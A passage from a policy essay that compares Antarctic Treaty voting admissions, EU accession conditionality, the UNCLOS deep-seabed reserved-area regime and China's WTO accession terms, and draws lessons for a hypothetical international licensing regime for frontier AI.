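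Members tried several times to get the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, an independent international scientific body, to give an opinion on the quality of applicants' research. Walton reports that it refused to do anything so political. A licensing regime that relied on outside experts would have to secure their agreement in advance, because scientists may not want to decide which governments get in.

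### Belarus and Canada

Belarus applied for a vote in 2019 and Canada in 2021. The *ATCM XLV Final Report*, the official record of the 2023 Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, summarises their evidence. Belarus had sent more than 90 scientists on 15 seasonal expeditions and had been building a station since 2015. Canada's researchers had written about 1,500 journal articles on Antarctica and the Southern Ocean. The United States, as the treaty's depositary, confirmed that both had complied with the 2017 guidelines. Some members still said that Belarus had not done substantial research, and its request failed. Canada postponed its application. Diplomatic Courier attributes Canada's caution to an expectation that Russia and China would reject the application in retaliation for the treatment of Belarus.

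Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before with Belarusian support, and Ukraine has a vote. At the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, 18 members including Ukraine blocked Belarus, according to *The Antarctic Treaty blocked the political initiatives of the Russian Federation*, a statement by Ukraine's polar agency, the National Antarctic Scientific Center. The agency's director cited Belarus's support for the war and its scientific cooperation with institutions in occupied Crimea. He also said Ukraine had made sure the official report gave the reason. According to that report, as quoted by Shibata, many parties saw no prospect of agreement "under current political circumstances", while others doubted the quality and diversity of Belarusian research.

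Shibata considers the legal basis for the political reason extremely weak. In his view, Article IX(2) creates an entitlement that depends only on research. He fears that members could later use the precedent against any applicant accused of violating the UN Charter, even though existing members face no such test. He would limit the precedent to cases where a state helps one voting member attack another. That limit seems sensible, because a government could hardly be expected to grant a veto to a country that is helping to invade it.

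The case against Canada is more closely tied to the published criteria. Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national programme, and some members said it had reported few activities of its own. But the Netherlands qualified without a station, and no guideline sets how much of an applicant's work must be independent. Russia and China have been the main objectors. Outsiders can't tell whether they are applying a strict standard or responding to the treatment of Belarus.

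The 2025 meeting in Milan again admitted neither country. In May 2026 the members met in Hiroshima and considered requests from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says the members examined each request "on its own merit" and reached no consensus on any. Colombia's request was not ready for a decision. The next meeting opens in Incheon, South Korea, on 17 May 2027.

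Türkiye had no obvious part in the dispute between Russia and Ukraine. Bloom, a former American diplomat who worked on polar affairs, reports in *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* that Türkiye had roughly tripled its Antarctic research output since 2016 and came close to agreement in private negotiations, but that India objected. *Antarctic Treaty backing for Ukraine-led protected sites*, a Ukrainian account in Odessa Journal, says that India wanted the members to admit all the applicants or none. If so, Türkiye's chances depended on Belarus's, which Türkiye could not change.

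A refused applicant has no practical appeal. Pannatier thought a dispute would probably fall under Article XI of the Antarctic Treaty, but that article allows a case to go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents.

Waiting would be a greater disadvantage for a state seeking a frontier licence than it is for an Antarctic applicant. States without a vote may attend the Antarctic meetings, speak and carry out research, so Canada can keep improving its case. A state excluded under a licensing regime could not lawfully train frontier systems, so it could never meet a test that required experience of training them. The test would have to be based on things the state could build while waiting, such as a competent regulator, secure data centres and the ability to evaluate models.

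### The Copenhagen criteria

The EU's test is much more detailed. At Copenhagen in June 1993, its member governments promised that the associated countries of central and eastern Europe could join once they met three conditions. A candidate must have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It must have a functioning market economy that can withstand competition within the EU. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership. The governments also mentioned the EU's capacity to absorb new members, which no candidate can control.

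Membership requires adopting the *acquis*, the existing body of EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, divides it into 35 chapters and has grouped most of them into six clusters since 2020. The Commission gives an opinion on each application and reports every year on what each candidate still lacks. A ministry can learn from these reports which food safety or public procurement laws it must change.

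But the Commission only advises. Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union requires the member governments to approve an application unanimously, the European Parliament to consent, and every member state to ratify the accession treaty. Governments must also agree unanimously at earlier stages, including when they grant candidate status and when they open or close each part of the negotiations. Existing members of the World Trade Organization similarly bargain over the terms on which a country may join.

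The system worked well for Slovakia. In 1997 the Commission assessed ten applicants from central and eastern Europe and found that Slovakia alone failed the political criteria, because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated the opposition and other institutions. The EU left it out of the first round of negotiations. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election. The new government carried out reforms, and the EU opened negotiations with Slovakia in early 2000. Slovakia joined in May 2004, on the same day as the countries that had begun negotiating earlier.

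### When candidates comply

In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier set out an "external incentives model" to explain why governments in the region adopted so many EU rules. In this model, a government adopts a rule if it values the EU's reward more than what it would lose politically at home. The model predicts more compliance when the conditions are clear, when the reward is large and will come soon, when the government believes the EU will grant the reward if it complies and withhold it if it doesn't, and when few powerful domestic groups stand to lose.

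They compared this model with two others, in which governments adopted EU rules because they came to see the rules as legitimate or because they were looking abroad for solutions to their own problems. *The Europeanization of Central and Eastern Europe* (2005), a book they edited, tested the explanations with case studies of several countries and policy areas, including minority rights, social policy and the environment.

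External incentives best explained the broad pattern of governments adopting EU rules. Before the EU made particular rules a condition of membership, governments adopted them patchily. Once it did, and membership was a credible prospect, governments adopted them across the board, even when this was burdensome. The domestic burden mostly affected the timing. Democratic reform was different because a leader such as Mečiar could lose office by making the changes. Even a credible offer of membership did not persuade him.

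In the inequality *pV* > *C*, the EU offered a large *V*. The finding suggests that *p*, the perceived chance of admission, mattered as much as the clarity of the rules.

The evidence is limited because nearly all the countries studied got in, which leaves few broken promises to compare with kept ones. The EU may also have made its firmest offers to countries that were likely to reform anyway. Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz partly addressed this second problem in 2008 with data on 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. After controlling for economic development and contact with the EU, they found that EU conditions had a strong effect on democracy where it offered membership, but offers of partnership or cooperation had no reliable effect. Statistical controls can't fully rule out that the EU chose promising countries, but membership offers did have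 more effect than lesser rewards, as the model predicts.

In 2020 Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier applied the model to later candidates in south-eastern Europe, where the EU's influence had been weaker. They attributed this to less favourable domestic conditions and a less credible promise of membership.

### North Macedonia

North Macedonia's experience shows how a promise of membership can lose credibility while the published criteria stay the same. The country became a candidate in December 2005, and in October 2009 the Commission recommended opening negotiations. Greece objected to the name "Macedonia", which is also the name of a Greek region, and the member governments did not act on the recommendation.

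In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to oppose its neighbour's membership of international organisations as long as the country applied under a provisional name. In 2008 it opposed the country's entry into NATO anyway. The International Court of Justice ruled by 15 votes to one in December 2011 that Greece had broken the agreement, but declined to order it to behave differently in future. Greece continued to withhold its consent in the EU. Independent adjudication did not change its decision because the ruling had few consequences for it.

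In 2018 Greece and Macedonia reached a settlement, and in February 2019 Macedonia became North Macedonia. Its government had accepted serious political damage because it believed that EU membership negotiations would follow. That October France refused to open them, arguing that the EU should first reform its accession procedure. The Commission proposed a new procedure that satisfied France, and in March 2020 the member states agreed to begin negotiations. That November Bulgaria blocked the negotiating framework because of disputes about history and the Macedonian language.

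A French compromise in July 2022 allowed membership talks to begin formally, on condition that North Macedonia add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. The 2021 census counted 3,504 Bulgarians in a population of about 1.8 million. The amendment needs 80 of the 120 votes in parliament, and the government elected in 2024 opposes it on the terms offered.

| Period | Who blocked | What it wanted | Relation to the Copenhagen criteria |
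|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2018 | Greece | A new name for the country | None |
| 2019 | France | A reformed accession procedure | None; the candidate could not supply it |
| 2020–2022 | Bulgaria | Concessions on history and language | None |
| Since 2022 | All members, through the agreed framework | Bulgarians named in the constitution | Some, since the criteria cover minorities |

At the end of 2025, twenty years after it became a candidate, North Macedonia had not passed the amendment or opened any of the six negotiating clusters. Albania, which had been moving through the process with it, had opened all six. The EU separated the two in 2024 so that one dispute would no longer hold up both. The Antarctic members have not managed to separate their applicants in this way.

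The North Macedonian government has suggested passing the amendment now but having it take effect only when the country joins. This is a reasonable response to time inconsistency, since the country already made one concession up front by changing its name and then faced another demand. Bulgaria has rejected the idea, presumably because it thinks it would lose its leverage once North Macedonia joined.

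The years when Greece withheld its consent fit the external incentives model but do not prove it. Nikola Gruevski's government became more authoritarian during that time, and by 2016 the Commission was describing "state capture". But Gruevski had his own reasons for weakening the courts, and a credible EU offer might not have stopped him. The change of name is better evidence, because a government accepted what its predecessors had refused for decades, at a time when it had reason to think the last obstacle was about to be removed.

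### Why members want a veto

A newcomer to either organisation gains power over the members who admitted it. Cyprus joined the EU in 2004 and has since used its vote to hold up parts of Türkiye's accession negotiations. Ukraine gained a vote on Antarctic decisions in 2004 and uses it against Russia's ally. Russia would probably have objected if it had known this would happen, and members who remember such cases will examine the next applicant's loyalties as well as its research.

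Admission is also hard to reverse. The EU's treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member, and suspending a member's voting rights requires all the others to agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values. Hungary met the criteria well enough to join in 2004, but its democratic institutions deteriorated after 2010. Some compliance does continue after admission. Sedelmeier found in 2008 that the states that joined in 2004 complied with EU law better in their first years than nearly all the older members.

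Antarctic members have a further argument for the veto, because seven of the founders claim territory there and the treaty sets those claims aside without settling them. These claimants might never have signed if a majority could admit states hostile to their claims and then outvote them. Pannatier defends the restricted group, arguing that states with direct experience of the continent have kept it stable for decades. Some of the founders' consent, and the treaty's durability, may therefore depend on the veto that frustrates Canada.

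These are good reasons for giving members a say in who receives a vote, but weaker reasons for letting one government block every intermediate step or make demands unrelated to the test. A frontier licence would also carry less power than EU membership. It could let a state train AI systems without giving it a vote on other applications, and inspectors could recommend revoking it. Revocation would not recall models already trained, so leading states would still have grounds for insisting on strict safety conditions, but not for using an applicant's licence to settle an unrelated dispute.

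### A clear test under a unanimous vote

The published criteria were useful even though existing members could veto applicants. Slovakia's reformers knew what to change, and the Netherlands could show that it didn't need a station to qualify. When Greece blocked North Macedonia despite the Commission's recommendation, everyone could see that the obstacle was the country's name.

That visibility helps an applicant only if a state suffers for being seen to refuse. Greece, France and Bulgaria suffered little. Other members might resent a veto, but they want to keep their own vetoes, so they have reason not to punish the state that used one. Published criteria may therefore have discouraged refusal even less in these two organisations than in the invented licence example.

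Unanimity also gets harder as the group grows. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to an applicant. The 12 members that Poland faced in 1977 would all agree about 54% of the time, while today's 29 would all agree about 23% of the time. Real objections are not independent, since allies tend to object together and a hesitant government may give way to its partners. But every state admitted under a unanimity rule adds another whose consent the next applicant needs. An EU applicant needs unanimous consent repeatedly. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of ten unanimous votes would have only a 35% chance of passing them all.

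If candidates comply because they expect membership, each veto on grounds unrelated to the criteria lowers the expected value of meeting them and makes the next reform harder to justify at home. A candidate that values membership at 100, values what it must give up at 40, and puts its chance of entry at 80% can expect to gain 40 by complying. If a new demand raises what it must give up to 60 and the veto cuts its estimated chance of entry to 50%, it can expect to lose 10 by complying. A sensible government would then stop trying to meet the criteria, even though they have not changed.

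Germany and Slovenia have proposed that EU governments decide the intermediate steps toward membership by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, and keep unanimity for the final decision. A single government could then no longer demand concessions at every stage, but it could still veto a candidate that had met every condition. Every member state would have to agree to the proposal for it to be adopted.

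## The deep seabed: a reserved share and a review clause that were renegotiated

Candidates for EU membership and applicants for a vote on Antarctica gain little until the existing members agree to admit them. The governments that wrote the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea tried to protect latecomers by setting mine sites aside for them from the start. Only a few industrial countries had companies that might mine the deep ocean floor, and other countries feared that those companies would take the best sites. In 1994, before anyone had mined commercially, the industrial countries got most of the accompanying promises removed.

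The companies wanted polymetallic nodules, rock-like lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The Convention makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, the "common heritage of mankind", and no state may claim any of it. A company may mine there only if a member state sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority gives it a contract.

### Half of every mine site

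Annex III of the Convention required an applicant to submit an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations. The applicant divided it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and handed over its survey data on both. The Authority then chose one part to keep. Because the Authority could take the more valuable part, an even split was the applicant's safest choice.

Only developing states, companies they sponsored, and the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, could mine the reserved part. The applicant paid to survey it. Because the Authority received its half before the applicant could start work on the other, time inconsistency was hardly a problem for this promise.

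A mine site is of little use to a country with no ships, machinery or capital. The Convention therefore required contractors to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Developing states that applied for reserved areas could demand the same. Member states also had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its borrowing.

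Article 151 limited how much the first miners could produce. The ceiling equalled the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth afterwards. If consumption grew by 30,000 tonnes a year, seabed miners could together produce up to 330,000 tonnes of nickel in their tenth year. The Authority had to reserve 38,000 tonnes of the allowance for the Enterprise. The limit mainly protected countries that mined nickel, copper and cobalt on land, but it also stopped the first companies from filling the market before others arrived.

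Article 155 contained the review clause. It required the Authority's Assembly, where every member has a vote, to convene a conference on the whole system fifteen years after 1 January of the year in which commercial production began. The conference would consider whether miners had developed the reserved areas as effectively as the others. If it reached no agreement within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. Existing contracts would keep their terms.

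If mining had begun in 1990, the review conference would have opened in 2005, and a majority could have rewritten the mining system from 2010. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, had about 120 members, so the industrial states could expect to be outvoted. By contrast, the 1995 conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could decide only how long that treaty would last.

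### What the industrial states wanted changed

In April 1982 the negotiating conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Ronald Reagan announced that his government would not sign. He accepted most of the Convention but objected to the seabed rules, including the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the lack of a guaranteed US seat on the Council. He also refused to let a review conference bind the United States to amendments that the Senate had not approved. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

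These governments could license seabed mining under their own laws instead of joining the Convention. The United States passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 to license its own companies, and West Germany, Britain, France and Japan soon passed similar laws. The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks in 1990 to bring these governments into the Convention. In November 1993 the sixtieth state ratified the Convention, so it would enter into force a year later whether they joined or not.

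The General Assembly adopted the result, an agreement on implementing the seabed part of the Convention, on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The Agreement did more than implement that part, because it prevails wherever the two conflict, according to the text of the United Nations resolution.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved areas | Half of each applicant's area | Kept, with new rights for the contributor |
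| Technology | Contractors must sell it on request | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the Authority may ask for cooperation |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states finance it | No duty to finance it; it must begin through joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling linked to nickel consumption | No ceiling; limits on subsidies |
| Council votes on substance | Majorities vary by subject | Two-thirds, unless most members of one chamber object |
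| Review | Conference 15 years after production begins | The Assembly may review at any time if the Council recommends it |

The new voting rule divides the Council's 36 members into four chambers. The main consumers of the metals, the main investors in seabed mining and the main exporters each form a chamber of four, and developing and regional members form the last. Three consumer countries can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. The Agreement also offers the largest economy a seat among the consumers. Governments still observed this in July 2026, when the Assembly elected Italy to that group on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

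A short paragraph, reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, changed Article 155. It removed the duty to hold the review conference, the conference's voting procedure and the power of three-quarters of the members to adopt amendments. Developing states therefore lost both a set date for renegotiating the rules and the majority vote that could have changed them. Amendments now follow the Convention's ordinary procedure, under which the Council must agree by consensus before the Assembly and the member states can act, so one Council member can block them.

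Even the reserved areas became less secure. A contractor that gave up an area now has first refusal on any joint venture there with the Enterprise. If the Enterprise does not apply for the area within 15 years of the area being reserved or of the Enterprise starting to operate independently, whichever is later, the contractor may apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The Enterprise still has only an interim director-general and does not operate independently, so the 15 years have not begun.

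### A betrayed promise or the price of membership

Developing states had treated the Convention as a package. They accepted the rules on navigation and military passage that the naval powers wanted, and regarded the seabed system as part of what they received in return. The 1994 Agreement can be read as the industrial states renegotiating their side of this bargain after developing states had kept theirs. It left the naval powers' gains intact but took back much of what developing states had gained on the seabed, and it bypassed the Convention's amendment procedure after 60 states had ratified the original terms.

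The other reading is that developing countries may have been better off with the reduced terms, because most industrial states had never ratified the original ones. Nearly all of the first 60 ratifications came from developing countries, which would have had to pay for the Authority themselves and could not have compelled companies from non-member states to sell technology. Metal prices were low and commercial mining was years away, so they gave up little at the time by making concessions. Many governments had also become friendlier to markets since 1982. Suppose the original promises were worth 100 to a developing state, with a 10% chance of delivery, and the reduced ones were worth 30, with a 60% chance. The reduced promises would then have the higher expected value, at 18 against 10.

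The second reading explains the 1994 decision better, because a right to demand technology from companies is nearly useless if their governments stay out. Germany, Italy, France, Japan and Britain joined within three years. The United States, whose objections had shaped much of the Agreement, signed it in 1994 but never ratified the Convention, because the Senate did not consent. It was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998.

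The drafters had tried to guard against this. The Agreement could enter into force only if at least seven of the states with early seabed investments accepted it, including five developed states. A companion clause, reproduced on i-law, would have ended provisional application in November 1998 if those states had not joined. Enough of them had joined by July 1996 without the United States. Because the condition required a number of states rather than particular ones, developing countries made their concessions permanently while the country that had asked for the most stayed outside. A frontier AI treaty with two leading states would need to name both in its condition for entry into force.

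### Who used the reserved areas

No developing state sought a reserved area until 2008, when companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga applied. Nauru (Naoero in recent documents) is a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people. Its company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), signed a 15-year exploration contract on 22 July 2011 (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order*, 2026). Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML) signed in January 2012. Each received about 75,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

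Companies from Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica followed. The Convention does not define "developing state", so China, already one of the largest investors in seabed exploration, could sponsor a state-owned company in an area reserved for developing states. If an AI regime reserves licences or computing power for excluded states, its drafters will have to decide when a state no longer counts as excluded.

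Critics say foreign companies gain most from this arrangement. NORI and TOML both belong to The Metals Company, which is incorporated in Canada and listed on Nasdaq. The sponsoring states receive payments, training and some influence over the project, but the company's shareholders would collect the profits. Survey data on the reserved sites also helped the company choose where to apply. Earlier contractors had paid for that data and surrendered it for the benefit of developing countries.

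Nauru could reply that it had no better option, because it could not finance a mining ship, the duty to sell technology had been abolished, and the Enterprise had no capital. The industrial states removed the means of mining in 1994, which left poor countries with a site they needed a foreign partner to use. The sponsors still gained a place in an industry they could not have entered alone. Members of the Authority are trying to define "effective control", which determines whether a company really answers to the state that sponsors it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they made progress in 2026 by looking at the facts of each relationship, but have not finished.

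### What a sponsor must do

Before its company received a contract, Nauru asked how much it would have to pay if mining went wrong. In 2010 it told the Authority's Council that it had assumed it could pass most of the risk to the company, and that it might not be able to afford the bill for serious damage. The Council referred the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an 11-judge part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

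The Chamber answered unanimously on 1 February 2011. A sponsoring state must use due diligence to make its contractor comply, which means passing suitable laws and enforcing them, but it does not have to guarantee compliance. The state also has duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach and requiring an environmental impact assessment. It is liable only if it fails in these duties and the failure causes damage. If the state has done everything required and the contractor cannot pay, some damage may go uncompensated, so the Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

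Nauru and others had hoped that developing states would face lighter duties. The Chamber held that the duties generally apply equally, because otherwise companies would set up in the countries with the weakest rules, which it called sponsoring states "of convenience". It allowed for differences in capability when applying the precautionary approach and said that developing states should receive training and other help. Tonga did not pass its seabed minerals law until 2014, and Nauru until 2015, when their companies already had contracts. An AI regime that let a small state sponsor a foreign laboratory would face the same risk, and the Chamber's approach of equal standards with help to meet them seems right there too.

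### A deadline that produced no rules

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). None of the contracts permits commercial mining. Commercial mining requires exploitation rules, usually called the mining code, which the Authority has not finished.

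To prevent endless delay, the 1994 Agreement lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council fails, it must still consider the application and may approve it provisionally. Nauru made this request in mid-2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 without finished rules, and the Council declared that commercial mining should not begin until they were in place. Nauru's company, NORI, did not apply, so the Council's duty to consider an application without finished rules was not tested.

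The delay has causes other than bad faith by states protecting a lead. Many members think scientists know too little about deep-sea life to set safe limits, and 46 countries now support a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Pacific states are divided. Nauru and Tonga sponsor mining companies, while Vanuatu is pressing for better scientific evidence. Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists environmental goals, the rights of coastal states, rules against monopolies and the cost of environmental harm among the issues still open in July 2026. Some delegates also worried that mining would earn too little to share. Leading AI states could raise similar safety doubts when a licence is due.

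No company has begun commercial deep-sea mining anywhere, as Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reported in November. So even if the industrial states had left Article 155 unchanged, the 15-year wait for its review conference would not have started. If production began in 2027, the conference would meet in 2042. The drafters had expected mining to come soon and tied the review to an event that the miners would largely control.

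The Convention separately requires the Assembly to review the system every five years, and the 1994 Agreement kept this requirement. The Assembly completed one full review, in 2017. In 2025 it deferred a second because several members wanted to finish the mining code first. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that the conservation group WWF criticised another postponement in 2026. The five-year schedule did not help much because members faced no consequences for missing it.

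### Licences from Washington

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in the Area. The order relies on the 1980 Act, which The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes as a stopgap while governments negotiated the Convention. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licenses, and only to American citizens and companies. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls AI chip exports.

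The Metals Company applied that month through an American subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA began allowing companies to apply for exploration and mining together, and the subsidiary did so the next day. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) puts the area at about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in the first application. The Legal 500 notes that parts of it overlap the areas NORI and TOML hold under contract with the Authority. Greenpeace told the Council that data the two companies collected under those contracts had been used to prepare the American application.

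Nauru and Tonga therefore risk losing their place in the project. Their sponsorship gave the company legal access to the reserved areas, but an American permit doesn't require a sponsor. What they receive from mining under such a permit will depend on their private agreements with the company.

Other reserved areas are at risk too. Applications made outside the Authority overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed reserved for the Enterprise, according to figures that delegates discussed in July 2026. The reserved share survived the 1994 negotiations and every member still recognises it, but the Authority holds only a legal right to the seabed. Nothing physically stops a ship from mining there, whereas goods can be locked in a warehouse or held by a third party.

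The American position has a basis in domestic law. The United States is not a party to the Convention and maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas open to every state. It told the Council that publishing an application does not amount to approving it. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, has said that unilateral mining would violate international law, and according to the Legal 500, it arguably breaches customary law. No court has ruled on whether unilateral mining in the Area is lawful.

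The company may get its permit soon. In November it said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That looks optimistic, since in August the company still listed certification and a draft environmental study for public comment among the remaining steps. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, an enthusiastic account of an industry conference, reports that a NOAA official promised the first commercial permit within 12 months. Conservation groups are also suing NOAA for certifying a separate exploration application from the company, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

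### A tribunal that cannot reach the outsider

The Authority responded by investigating its contractors. In January 2026 it asked all 21 whether anything might put them in breach of their contracts, and its Legal and Technical Commission selected two for closer attention. NORI called the request unlawful. On 5 June NORI and TOML sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The suit is the chamber's first contested case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

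NORI wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry. In a unanimous order on 18 July they let it continue, but required the Authority to observe due process and explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them. The Council extended NORI's exploration contract the same month. Many members insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry.

This tribunal is more useful than the International Court of Justice was for the Marshall Islands, because members accept its jurisdiction over seabed disputes when they join the Convention, and companies as well as states can bring cases. However, Article 189 bars it from second-guessing the Authority's use of its discretion, so the judges could examine how the inquiry treated NORI but not whether the Authority was wise to open it. An excluded AI state with the same right of appeal could challenge a secret or unfair procedure, but might lose if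 the licensing body had followed its rules and judged the applicant unsafe.

The Chamber has no jurisdiction over the United States, which never joined. In July 2026 the Assembly considered asking it for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Authority, but could not agree. Malta will lead work on possible questions before the next session. The Council next meets on 8 March 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. By then NOAA may have issued the first commercial mining permit for the Area.

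## China in the World Trade Organization: an expiry date and a tribunal

The United States stayed out of the seabed convention, but it belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as do the European Union and China. Every WTO member accepts in advance that another can take it before a panel of adjudicators. When China joined in December 2001, it agreed to let other members treat its prices as unreliable, under a provision that would expire, at least in part, on 11 December 2016. The EU and the United States continued to treat Chinese prices that way after that date, and China filed complaints. It halted its case against the EU before the panel could publish a ruling.

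### Joining on terms to be agreed

Article XII of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* allows a state to join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". It lists no criteria, so applicants, unlike candidates for the EU, have no published test to prepare for. Two-thirds of the members can approve the terms, but in practice they wait for consensus. Article XIII also lets any member refuse to apply the agreements to a newcomer if it gives notice before the terms are approved. A large importer can therefore demand concessions and withhold WTO treatment until the applicant makes them.

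The founding members accepted a common set of agreements in 1995. A newcomer accepts the same agreements plus whatever else is asked by the existing members, who have little reason to limit their demands because the extra duties will not bind them. China reached its most important bargain with the United States on 15 November 1999, after six days and nights of talks that Wu described in the South China Morning Post. It became the 143rd member on 11 December 2001, according to Stewart's *Accession of the People's Republic of China to the World Trade Organization*.

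The WTO protocol *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) sets out China's entry terms. China promised to let markets set nearly all prices and to abolish export taxes except on listed goods. Older members have no general duty to do either. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, enforced the promise on export taxes strictly. In a 2012 case about industrial raw materials, it held that China could not invoke the usual exceptions for health and conservation because the protocol's clause on export taxes did not mention them. Adjudicators were thus enforcing China's entry terms against it well before China asked them to enforce the term that was due to expire.

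### What the clause was worth

A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its "normal value", which is usually the price at home. The importing country may then charge an anti-dumping duty of up to the difference. But if a government controls the price of steel, electricity or credit, the home price is a poor guide to the product's real cost. Section 15 of the protocol therefore let importing countries disregard Chinese prices and costs unless the producers under investigation could "clearly show" that market conditions prevailed in their industry.

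Suppose a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $100 at home and exports it to the EU for $95. Using the Chinese price, the dumping margin is $5, or 5.3% of the export price. Under Section 15, the EU could instead use the price of a similar bicycle in a third country. If that was $140, the margin would be $45, or 47.4%. On a shipment of 10,000 bicycles worth $950,000, the maximum duty would rise from $50,000 to $450,000. The EU often charges less than the full margin when a lower duty would be enough to protect its own producers, so the difference in practice could be smaller.

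### Three ways out, one with a date

Section 15(d) set out three ways for the dumping provisions in Section 15(a) to end, in whole or in part. If China proved under an importing member's law that it was a market economy, that member had to stop applying Section 15(a). If China proved the same for one industry, the provisions stopped applying to that industry. And "in any event", subparagraph (a)(ii) would expire 15 years after accession.

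Only the expiry date did not depend on the importer's opinion. American law, for example, gives officials six factors for deciding whether a country is a market economy, including state ownership, how freely employers and workers bargain over wages, and any other factor officials consider appropriate. Companies can't challenge the finding in court during an anti-dumping investigation. Some smaller economies were easier to persuade. New Zealand recognised China as a market economy in 2004 and Australia did in 2005, while both were seeking trade agreements with it.

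The expiry date applied only to Section 15(a)(ii), which let importing countries use other prices in place of Chinese ones when Chinese producers could not prove market conditions. Section 15(a)(i), which obliges importing countries to use Chinese prices when producers do prove market conditions, stayed in force, as did the opening sentence of Section 15(a), which mentions both methods.

China argued that importing countries had lost their permission to ignore Chinese prices and now had to use them. The EU and the United States replied that the surviving text still allowed both methods. Scholars had disagreed for years, and two articles in the same trade law journal reached opposite conclusions. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* found no promise of automatic market economy status in the text. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Accession Protocol* used the report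 of the working party that had negotiated the terms to support China's reading. China could also cite a passing remark by the Appellate Body, in a 2011 case about screws and bolts, that Section 15(a) would expire in December 2016.

Several governments that took part in China's later case as third parties suggested a compromise, in which the two subparagraphs differed mainly in who had the burden of proof. On that reading, Chinese producers had to prove market conditions until December 2016, and afterwards importers had to prove their absence. The panel asked the United States about this compromise in a question reproduced in the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Responses to the Panel's Questions Following the First Panel Meeting* (2018).

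The compromise seems the best reading of a badly drafted clause, because only it gives some effect to both the expiry date and the surviving parts of Section 15(a). If the importers were right, the expiry would have changed almost nothing, and it would be odd to negotiate a date for that. China's reading would have left the surviving parts with almost no effect.

### New methods for the old duties

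The importers had more to lose in 2016 than when they signed, because Chinese goods exports had grown from about $266 billion in 2001 to about $2.1 trillion. In the terms of the licence example, the restriction had become more valuable to the side that was supposed to give it up, partly because China's membership had been a success.

Until 2017 the EU compared Chinese export prices with prices in an "analogue country" outside the EU. Agence Europe's *Beijing does not wish to conclude its dispute* describes the law that replaced this method, under which the European Commission investigates case by case whether market distortions are significant. The new law drops the list of WTO members treated as non-market economies and formally applies to every member. When the Commission finds significant distortions, it can calculate the price used for comparison, called the normal value, from undistorted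 prices for materials, energy and labour. Its first country report under the new law, more than 450 pages long, was about China.

In the bicycle example, suppose the factory's inputs would cost $35 more at those undistorted prices. The normal value becomes $135, the margin is 42.1%, and the maximum duty on the shipment is $400,000. The EU had accepted the burden of proof, so the expiry date had an effect. But one long report can serve in many investigations, which lightens that burden. *EU imposes anti-dumping measures on Chinese tyre firms* (Xu, 2026) reports that the EU was still adding duties in July 2026, in this case on Chinese tyres.

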